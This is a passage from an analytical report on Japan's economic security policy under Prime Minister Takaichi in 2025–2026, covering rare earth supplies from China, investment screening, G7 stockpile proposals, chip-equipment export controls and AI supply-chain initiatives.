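Higher prices also work slowly, so a price floor would do little for a factory that is short of yttrium now. After fifteen years of Japanese support for Lynas, China remained Japan's main supplier. Jian Junbo of Fudan University in Shanghai said in Global Times' *Takaichi seeks G7 framework to counter China's export curbs* (2026) that a supply chain without China would be extremely difficult to build, since it needs refining and processing as well as mines. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but CSIS reached much the same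 view of how long this would take. The Global Times article also cites a European Court of Auditors report, which found the EU's 2030 targets for critical minerals "out of reach".

In PwC Japan's October survey, fewer than a quarter of firms were considering a move out of China. Takaichi's goal of strategic autonomy does not require them to leave, because a company can stay in China to serve Chinese customers and still buy its magnets elsewhere. But the survey suggests that nine months of Chinese export restrictions had not made most firms rethink where they operate, so the government will probably have to pay for much of the diversification.

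### The Economic Security Promotion Act

The main Japanese law in this field is the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. It lets the government designate goods as critical and subsidise companies that secure supplies of them. It also gives the state a role in protecting essential infrastructure. In 2025, this covered 15 sectors, including electricity, communications and finance (The Japan News, *Economic Security Promotion Law*, 2025).

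Takaichi ordered a revision on 7 November 2025, telling a government panel that Japan faced its "most challenging and complex economic security situation" since the war, according to The Japan Times (2025). She made her remark on Taiwan the same day, so the order was not a response to the Chinese retaliation that followed. By February, however, Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote Economic Security-Linked Biz Projects Abroad* (2026) listed China's growing economic coercion, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and competition in AI among the reasons for the revision.

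The Diet passed the revised law on 10 June 2026. MLex's *Japanese cabinet approves draft bill to amend Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026) reports that the bill lets the government support services needed to keep critical goods flowing and adds medical services to the list of protected infrastructure. The law also creates a system for backing overseas projects such as ports and refuelling bases. The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation can make subordinated investments in them, so it takes losses before private investors do. Jiji Press' *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026) adds that a government research institute will set up a think tank on economic security, and that officials and companies will discuss supply chains in a new council. According to a column by the company Timewell, the provisions on supply take effect within six months of promulgation.

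Most of the opposition voted for the law, but the Communist Party and three smaller groups voted against it. Mikishi Daimon, a Communist Party member, warned that the state might monitor think-tank researchers and restrict their work. The revision makes it easier to finance routes and services abroad, but it does not create a new source of heavy rare earths.

The government has not yet decided what place economic security will have in the new National Security Strategy, one of three security documents due for revision by the end of 2026. The LDP approved a draft proposal for the revision in June. Xinhua's *Japan passes legislation facilitating public employees' concurrent service as SDF reserve personnel* (2026) highlighted the proposal's calls for more defence spending and more military reservists. As of early December, the government had not published the new strategy.

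### Screening foreign investors

Japan now has the committee on foreign investment that Takaichi promised in February. It is modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can advise the president to block a foreign takeover. The LDP's coalition agreement with the Japan Innovation Party already included the idea, as Jiji Press' *Japan to Establish Own Version of CFIUS* (2026) reported in January.

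Japan already screens foreign investments under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. A foreign investor buying into a sensitive industry must notify the government first and generally wait 30 days while officials review the deal. For listed companies, this duty can apply from a stake of 1 per cent. An amendment promulgated on 5 June 2026 closes several gaps. Debevoise's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel* (2026) explains that the amendment extends the rules to some purchases of a foreign company that owns shares in a Japanese one, and to people in Japan who act for a foreign investor. Officials can also investigate certain deals for up to five years after completion, even if the investor did not have to give prior notice.

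The Japan Foreign Investment Committee held its first meeting on 29 June. The finance ministry and the National Security Secretariat co-chair it, and the industry and defence ministries take part. Takaichi told the meeting that consistent reviews would "enhance predictability for foreign investors", according to Jiji Press's *Japan Launches Panel to Review Foreign Investment*. The committee is weaker than the American committee it is modelled on, because formal authority to review a deal remains with the finance minister and the minister for the industry concerned. Most of the new rules take effect within a year of promulgation, and the cabinet has not yet decided many of the details.

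Screening foreign investment does more to stop technology leaking out of Japan than to secure imports. It could still help with autonomy by keeping a foreign buyer from taking over one of the few Japanese companies able to replace a Chinese supplier.

### Seabed mining near Minamitorishima

Japan may have rare earths of its own in the mud around Minamitorishima, a remote island in the Pacific. Takaichi promised in February to "fast-track" their use. The deposits lie about 6,000 metres down, and Japan scheduled its first mining tests there for January 2026.

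A successful test would show that a ship can lift the mud. Japan would then have to lift it continuously, separate the metals and sell them at a price manufacturers would pay. This is the difficulty Takaichi described in Hanoi, and it is likely to be worse at that depth than at an ordinary mine. The seabed could matter a great deal in the long run, but it cannot replace the dysprosium that China has stopped sending.

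A bill before the Diet would let JOGMEC invest in more kinds of projects, including metal mining and smelting. The lower house passed it on 24 November 2026, with only the Communists opposed, according to a Japanese-language report by the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). The upper house had until the session ended on 12 December to approve it. Much of the bill concerns oil and gas transport and carbon storage, so it is only partly a response to China.

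### Joint stockpiles and the G7

Takaichi made her most ambitious proposal at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 15 June 2026. She suggested that members help one another set up stockpiles of critical minerals and then link them, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *G7 Evian Summit Working Dinner* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan PM Takaichi Proposes G7 Joint Reserves for Key Minerals* (2026) described the aim as countering Chinese export controls. Before the summit, the newspaper Yomiuri had reported a more demanding plan, according to Global Times. Each country would hold at least 90 days' supply, and all would release stocks together in an emergency, in cooperation with the International Energy Agency (IEA).

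A stockpile gives a country time to find other suppliers. If China provided 63 per cent of a metal and stopped selling it, stocks equal to 90 days of normal use would fill the gap for about 143 days. For the heavy rare earths, which come almost entirely from China, the same stocks would last little more than 90 days. China's restrictions on Japan have already lasted far longer. Filling a stockpile during a shortage takes metal away from factories, so governments need to start while supplies are plentiful.

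The summit adopted a looser version on 17 June. The leaders committed to increasing their own stockpiles "where appropriate" and agreed to exchange information on how to buy and release stocks, drawing on JOGMEC's experience. They also promised a mechanism for warning one another of shortages. The declaration does not set a 90-day minimum or require members to share metal with one that runs out. In *FOCUS* (2026), Jiji Press quoted a Japanese official as saying that "other countries can readily embrace" the initiative.

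The leaders set more specific goals for diversification. For rare earths and permanent magnets, they aim to cut dependence on any single supplier outside the G7 and its partners to below 60 per cent by 2030, and to 50 per cent as soon as possible. Japan's dependence on China was 63 per cent in 2024, already close to the first target, at least for metals. The G7 could also meet a target for rare earths as a whole by buying more light rare earths elsewhere, without solving the worst problem, which is that China supplies almost all the dysprosium. The leaders counted 195 new projects since the start of 2026, with investment of 64 billion euros, and promised recycling targets by the end of the year.

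Takaichi's argument about prices gained some support. The declaration lists price floors, price-gap subsidies and import quotas among the measures the G7 will continue to "explore". An annex by the G7 (2026) sets up a critical minerals alliance whose members will discuss these measures further. Officials will meet at least every three months, and progress will be reviewed yearly. But the alliance is non-binding, and its support office cannot make decisions. The Evian summit gave Japan political backing and a place to negotiate, but did not settle who will pay for more expensive metals.

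### How far Washington helped

Japan's most important partner is the United States. Takaichi and President Trump signed a framework on mining and processing critical minerals in Tokyo in October 2025, shortly before her remark on Taiwan, and the two governments reached a further minerals agreement in March 2026. In June, NTD's *G7 Sets up Critical Minerals Alliance, Platform to Cut Reliance on China* (2026) reported that Washington was expected to propose legally binding deals with Japan and the European Union. This suggests that Washington did not consider the existing arrangements firm enough.

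Such agreements may eventually produce new mines and refineries, but Tokyo also wanted help against the pressure it already faced. According to The Star's *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (2026), Japan had expected stronger American support after Beijing retaliated, but analysts thought Washington had held back.

Washington appears to have made some effort to help Japan. On 9 June a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an American request that China resume rare earth exports to Japan. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, answered by repeating China's case for the ban. Exports of the most restricted metals had not recovered by the autumn, and Japan was still seeking American help in October. Any American pressure therefore failed, but the continuing shortage is not evidence of how hard Washington pushed.

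Seiko Mimaki, a professor at Doshisha University in Kyoto, warned in comments to the newspaper Nikkei, which Global Times repeated, that Japan had become the G7 member with the worst relations with China while the United States and Europe wanted better ones. The British and German leaders had visited Beijing early in 2026. Her warning is more persuasive about Taiwan than about minerals, because other G7 members also depend on Chinese rare earths and so have their own reasons to cooperate with Japan on supply, even if they dislike its quarrel with Beijing.

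### Is Japan building a bloc?

Chinese critics accuse Takaichi of using economic security to rally other countries against China. Lü Chao of the Liaoning Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that her G7 proposal served political ends more than real concern about supplies. Japan's Communist Party makes a similar complaint. Its newspaper, Akahata, reported that the government denied having any specific country in mind when it revised the Economic Security Promotion Act. Akahata argued that the law in practice follows an American strategy of dividing the world economy into blocs and containing China.

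The government's denial is hard to believe, given how often Takaichi and her ministers have complained about Chinese controls. The G7 plan also separates insiders from outsiders, since its 60 per cent limit applies only to suppliers outside the G7 and its partners, and new members of the minerals alliance need existing members' approval. The declaration avoids naming China, as Northey (2026) noted in *G7 leaders roll out plan to cut reliance on China for minerals*, but no other country supplies enough rare earths for the limit to affect it.

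Containment is too strong a word, because a country that met the target could still buy more than half of its rare earths from China, and the declaration does not ban Chinese minerals. Lü's claim that Japan has no genuine worry about supplies is also hard to reconcile with the fall in Chinese exports since late 2025. Takaichi is organising a group of buyers who want to depend less on China, in large part because of China's own actions.

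## Strategic indispensability: chips, AI and Japan's own export controls

Japan also sells goods that China would struggle to replace. In Japanese policy, strategic indispensability means making goods that other countries cannot easily get elsewhere. Takaichi told the Diet in February that Japan must ensure both indispensability and autonomy, which limits what other governments can do to Japan. Being indispensable also gives those governments a reason not to attempt coercion.

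If China stopped selling dysprosium, the ban would do Japan little harm as long as Japan had a second supplier. Without one, Japan might still deter the ban, provided that Chinese chip factories depend on Japanese machines and Beijing believes Tokyo would withhold them. Indispensability therefore works only if Beijing expects retaliation, whereas a stockpile helps either way. Indispensability is cheaper than a stockpile, though, because the companies that provide it make a profit.

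### What China buys from Japan

Japan's strongest position is in the machines that make chips. Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric sell front-end equipment, which forms circuits on silicon wafers. Advantest makes testing machines, and Disco makes tools that grind and cut finished wafers. These five companies sold equipment worth 1.47 trillion yen in China in the fiscal year to March 2026, according to Nikkei figures relayed by the Chinese-language site Huaqiao Wang (2026). China's total market for such equipment was about $49.3 billion in 2025, so the five firms had a little under a fifth of it at mid-2026 exchange rates. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different periods, and it leaves out other Japanese suppliers such as Nikon and Canon.

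In October 2026 the Chinese broker Huaxi Securities reported that China's chip industry had a long way to go to end its dependence on Japan, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, China Shifting to Selective Economic Dependence* (2026). A Chinese broker has little reason to exaggerate Japan's importance, and purchasing data support its assessment. Chinese toolmakers supplied only 21 per cent, by value, of the front-end equipment that factories in China bought in 2025.

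That 21 per cent was up from 10 per cent in 2021, however. In etching, which carves circuit patterns into the wafer, the Chinese share rose from 10 to 37 per cent over the same four years, according to a report on the Chinese portal Ifeng. In cleaning it rose only from 23 to 30 per cent. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, gives a higher overall figure of 35 per cent for 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier. The two overall figures may differ because one is measured by value and the other by number of machines. The memory-chip maker YMTC wants 70 per cent of its tools to be Chinese, though Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, notes that its advanced products still need foreign tools.

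Japanese companies have begun to lose sales as a result. Wang (2026) reported in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* that the five toolmakers' revenue in China fell by 12 per cent in the year to March. This was the first fall on record, and the market had hardly shrunk. The three front-end companies' revenue fell by nearly 20 per cent, while Advantest's sales grew by about 20 per cent and Disco's by almost 10. Japan is thus becoming easier to replace in some processes, though it remains hard to replace in others.

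Japan also depends on China as a customer. China provided 27 per cent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, down from a peak of 50 per cent in 2024. Chinese officials know that a ban on sales to China would immediately hurt the company, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment.

Japan is also a major supplier of chip materials, including silicon wafers and the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits. China still imposed steep provisional duties on Japanese dichlorosilane in September.

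### Japan's export controls since 2023

Japan already restricts exports of its most advanced chip equipment. Since 23 July 2023, exporters have needed a licence for 23 types of machine and the related technology. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) lists the categories as cleaning, deposition (laying down thin films), annealing (heat treatment), lithography (printing circuit patterns with light), etching and testing. About ten Japanese companies had to apply for licences. Takaichi was minister for economic security at the time, but METI, the industry ministry, issued the rules.

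The rules do not name China. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes that they apply regardless of destination. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then industry minister, said the government did "not have one particular country in mind" and would consider the danger of military use, according to TechHQ's *Japan announces restrictions on chip gear exports*.

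In practice, the controls mainly affect China. Exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. China is not one of them. Japan tightened its controls after months of American lobbying for limits on sales to China, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023).

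Japan announced further controls on semiconductors and related items in April 2024. In January 2025 it published a draft adding 21 more items to the list, including equipment for advanced chips and quantum computers. A news report reproduced by the trade database Market Access Map described the draft as the third expansion in less than two years. All three expansions came before Takaichi became prime minister.

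China objected to the 2023 controls from the start, calling them "an abuse" of trade policy. After Japan, the United States and the Netherlands had all tightened their rules that year, it restricted its own exports of gallium and germanium. According to the news site Domino Theory, Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had privately threatened "severe" retaliation if Japan went further. Toyota warned officials in Tokyo that Beijing might cut off the critical minerals carmakers need, according to Verdict. Japan still published its next draft controls four months later. China did later cut off minerals, as Toyota had feared, but cited Taiwan as the reason.

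### Pressure from Washington

American politicians want Japan to go much further with its export controls. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026) names Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML as examples of the firms the bill is meant to reach.

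The bill covers every plant run by five Chinese companies, including Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to show progress towards matching restrictions, according to Senator Ricketts, who sponsors the bill (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). If they did not, the US Commerce Department would impose its own controls on their companies' products through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets Washington regulate goods made abroad with American software, technology or components. Washington could lift these controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones, according to Timewell.

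Servicing chip machines may matter more than selling them, because the machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. A factory that loses its service engineers will eventually lose production on tools it already owns. American toolmakers are barred from servicing advanced Chinese plants, but Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies do so, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Tokyo could therefore hurt Chinese chipmakers faster by stopping this servicing than by refusing to sell new machines. China's private warning in 2024 covered servicing as well as sales.

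In early December the bill's supporters were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill before Congress left for the holidays, according to a Chinese-language report by Ye (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told his parliament that tying it to the defence bill had made it much more likely to pass, Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports. Germany, France and three other EU countries backed the Dutch opposition at a meeting on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

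Takaichi's government does not appear to have taken a public position on the American bill. Japan was asking Washington for help with Chinese minerals in October, which makes this a poor time to oppose the bill, but open support could bring more Chinese retaliation. There is also a legal obstacle. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that Japan and the Netherlands would need to do a good deal of legislative work at home before joining a small group that controls exports of some lithography machines.

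The bill would also weaken indispensability as a deterrent. Once Japan had stopped supplying equipment to the main Chinese chipmakers at Washington's request, it would have little left to threaten to withhold in a dispute of its own.

### Are Japan's controls coercive too?

If China's export controls are economic coercion, it is fair to ask why Japan's are not. Both governments restrict dual-use goods in the name of national security, and each accuses the other of abusing that justification. In 2024 China's commerce ministry said Japan's new controls defined national security too broadly and would disrupt supply chains (TechNode, 2024). METI objects that China's controls "specifically target Japan".

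METI's answer is weak because Japan's rules, though they don't name China, came out of talks about restricting exports to it. A better reply is that Japan has made no political demand. Chinese chipmakers would not get Japanese machines more easily if Beijing withdrew a statement or changed its policy on Taiwan. Japan is trying to slow the growth of a military capability rather than change Chinese policy.

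This reply answers China's pressure for a retraction, but it could also justify some of what China has done. China says it lists Japanese organisations to protect its security and prevent proliferation (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026, *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list*). China's refusal to supply a naval research centre is much like Japan's refusal to supply a chip plant that might serve the Chinese army. The case against China depends on its other measures, above all the link to Takaichi's remark and the collapse in supplies of metals for civilian factories.

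Japan's export controls are not coercion, because Japan has attached no demand to them, but they harm civilians too. Advanced chips go into phones and data centres as well as weapons, and a plant that cannot buy an etching machine cannot make chips for any of them.

The reply would fail completely if Takaichi offered to relax chip controls in return for rare earths, or threatened to tighten them until shipments resumed, because Japan's controls would then come with a demand. This may be one reason she proposed no such exchange in Hanoi or in her opening statement to the press in July, where she described semiconductors as a dependable source of revenue in the near term. But a government gets less deterrence from its goods if it never suggests it might withhold them. So far, Takaichi has chosen to keep the clearest distinction between Japan's controls and China's rather than use Japan's chip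 equipment as a threat.

Indispensability seems not to have deterred China in 2026, since Beijing restricted minerals anyway. It may have limited the damage, but there is no direct evidence of that. Restricting exports would also do Japan lasting harm. Hotaka Machida, a former Japanese diplomat, writes in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *China, Rare Earths and 'Weaponized Interdependence'* that China's 2010 halt in shipments to Japan drove buyers to diversify and ruined many Chinese rare earth companies. American-led chip controls have similarly hastened the growth of Chinese toolmakers, according to Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*. Dozens of these firms now compete in China.

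The MATCH Act further complicates the comparison because it would restrict Japanese companies unless Tokyo changed its export policy by a deadline. That is close to the ordinary definition of economic coercion, although the pressure comes from Japan's main ally and concerns a goal Japan partly shares.

### What Takaichi has said about AI

In Hanoi in May, Takaichi said that every country should make "winning the intensifying competitions" in AI a top priority, but that no country could easily secure enough computing power, data infrastructure and talent alone. She proposed pooling them with Vietnam and other like-minded countries. Her revision of FOIP accordingly includes AI infrastructure in the first of its three priorities, alongside supplies of energy and critical materials.

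One plan is to develop AI models with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The partners would build some models that reflect Asia's languages and cultures and others for particular industries. They would also train specialists and improve digital infrastructure. This could suit Japan, because its companies would struggle to outspend the largest American and Chinese developers on general models, but Southeast Asian governments might value a partner that helped them build their own. Takaichi gave no budget or timetable in the speech.

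She also proposed a "FOIP Digital Corridor" to carry the data. It would consist of undersea cables, satellite links, all-optical networks and Open RAN, which lets operators build mobile networks with interchangeable parts from different suppliers. Open RAN would make it easier to avoid Huawei, a leading maker of conventional network equipment, though Takaichi did not mention the company.

Japan has made similar arrangements with India. In July the two governments reaffirmed a goal of bringing 500 Indian AI professionals to Japan by 2030, and research institutes from both countries agreed to work together on large language models, according to The Week's *How India, Japan forged a new AI pact* (2026).

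Takaichi does not appear to have named China as a rival in AI. Her only mention of China in Hanoi was about exploring the Moon. In her February video message to the AI Impact Summit in India, she stressed "trustworthiness" and the risks to information security. Nor does she seem to have commented on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot drew worldwide attention in early 2025, when she was not in the government. Japan Today reported that her predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba, promised a basic plan for safe AI. According to The Asia Business Daily, the LDP's policy chief, Itsunori Onodera, wanted people to stop downloading the chatbot and complained that it described the Senkaku Islands as Chinese territory.

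On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, part of a draft that would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to its controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). Takaichi has apparently not commented publicly on the draft.

Takaichi's most urgent warning about AI concerned Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that is very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. In May she called Japan's response to it a "race against time". Only a few organisations had access to the model, and Japan's three largest banks were trying to join them, according to Adnkronos' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026). In August, government experts discussed the danger that foreign providers of advanced AI might suspend their services or extract data, and urged the government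 to secure continuous access and strengthen Japanese AI, according to an automated OECD summary (2026). Takaichi's case for strategic autonomy therefore applies to AI as well, but here Japan depends partly on the United States.

### Pax Silica

Japan joined the American-led group on AI supply chains at its launch on 12 December 2025, signing the Pax Silica Declaration with the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Singapore and South Korea, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The group had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank. In June Japan and 34 other governments signed a separate statement on AI cooperation.

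The declaration covers the whole supply chain from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. Its members intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect sensitive technology and respond to dumping and overcapacity. They also promise to "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners. This could reduce the risk that a foreign supplier withdraws its service, but it doesn't guarantee access. Most of the text consists of shared beliefs and intentions, with no quotas or deadlines.

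The text does not mention China, but Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said a common approach would help the partners block China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, according to Jiji Press' *U.S. to Form Supply Chain Coalition with Japan, Others* (2025).

Japan signed five weeks after Takaichi's remark on Taiwan, but the evidence suggests it was not responding to Chinese pressure. In a joint statement issued the day before Japan signed, the Japanese and US governments traced their cooperation to her October meeting with Trump and the agreements on minerals, shipbuilding and technology that followed. Washington also designed the group for many countries that had no dispute with China over her remark.

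### The money, and what the dispute changed

In July 2026 Takaichi's government approved a strategy for 370 trillion yen ($2.3 trillion) of investment in AI, semiconductors and other strategic industries through fiscal 2040, according to *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy* (Li, 2026). That averages about 25 trillion yen a year over fifteen years, spread across many industries. The total combines public and private money, so reaching it will depend heavily on whether companies invest as the government hopes.

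Takaichi explained the choices at a press conference that month. The strategy covers 17 fields and 62 products and technologies, picked with the help of 186 experts and company representatives. She expects chips to earn money soon and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines, to follow. The government will provide multi-year funding for the fields that matter most for economic security and manage that money separately in special accounts, according to the transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. This should help chipmakers, since a factory takes years to build and an annual budget gives its owner little certainty.

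METI drew up its semiconductor strategy in June 2021 and revised it in June 2023, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Under it, the government has given its largest backing for chips to Rapidus, a Japanese company that aims to mass-produce advanced 2-nanometre logic chips in 2027, and to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's plants in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. TSMC's plants increase Japan's autonomy by giving its manufacturers a domestic supply of chips. Rapidus could make Japan indispensable, but only if it can produce chips that few others can and persuade foreign customers to buy them.

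The dispute with China caused little of this. Japan had begun subsidising chip plants and restricting equipment exports years before, and it announced the AI initiative with ASEAN in October 2025, the month before the remark. Kousuke Saito of Sophia University writes in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Takaichi is right to call for a 'new technology-driven nation'* that Takaichi's technology policy "repackages elements of earlier policies". He attributes the new urgency to rivalry between the United States and China and to wider acceptance of dual-use research in Japan.

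The July strategy is harder to judge because it came six months after China's export ban. The ban may have strengthened the case for the special accounts, which protect economic security spending from yearly bargaining. But Takaichi had called for larger state investment before she took office, and she defended the strategy in July mainly as a cure for weak growth.
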